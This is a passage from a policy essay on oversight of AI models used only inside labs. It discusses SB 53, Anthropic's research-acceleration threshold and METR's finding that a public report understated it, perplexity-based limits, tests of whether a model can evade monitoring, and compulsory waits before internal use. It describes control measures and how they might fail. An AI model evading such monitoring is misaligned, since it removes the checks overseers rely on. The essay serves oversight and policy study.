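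A lab can do more about a shortage of chips than about slow feedback from customers. It can buy more chips or find algorithms that need fewer, and automated researchers are likely to be good at finding them. A lab can pay to recruit more customers for a trial, but it can't make them decide sooner whether they regret a purchase.

### Rules for models in use only inside a lab

Many rules for AI take effect when a developer releases a model. If broad ability requires deployment, as Reed thinks, a model would have to be in public use before it could become superhuman at everything, which would give regulators some warning. If purpose-built tasks and internal use are enough, the most capable model in the world could work inside one company for months before any release rule applied. If Patel is right, rules that delay a release would also delay what the model learns from customers, so labs would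 resist them more than they do now.

Even on Reed's view, internal use needs some oversight, because his exception for coding covers the abilities that would worry a government soonest. A model can become very good at finding weaknesses in software, or at speeding up the next model's development, without the slow feedback it may need to learn broader abilities such as running a shop.

Some oversight already exists. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time its AI reaches that threshold, the company plans to have stronger protection against model theft and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

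These arrangements rely heavily on what the company chooses to show. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low and concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support it. In an August report, Anthropic said its models were still below the two-years-in-one threshold. METR later found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other labs go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but it supports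 showing the evidence privately to a regulator rather than letting the company decide who sees it.

Pachocki proposes that labs agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor models well enough. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Such a limit would apply before anyone used the model, inside or outside the lab. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the labs. He also suggests that labs wait a while before using a new model internally to build its successor.

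That last suggestion would restore some of the waiting that automation removes. Suppose each generation of models takes a year to develop at the old human pace. If AI doubled that pace, a compulsory month's wait before internal use would lengthen development from six months to seven and cut the speed-up only from 2 to 1.7. If AI made development 25 times as fast, the same wait would lengthen it from two weeks to six and cut the speed-up from 25 to about 8. A fixed delay would therefore slow a lab only slightly now, and would slow it most when outsiders had the least time to check its models. It would work only if outsiders could confirm that the lab was waiting, and a lab whose rivals had not agreed to wait would have a strong reason to cheat.
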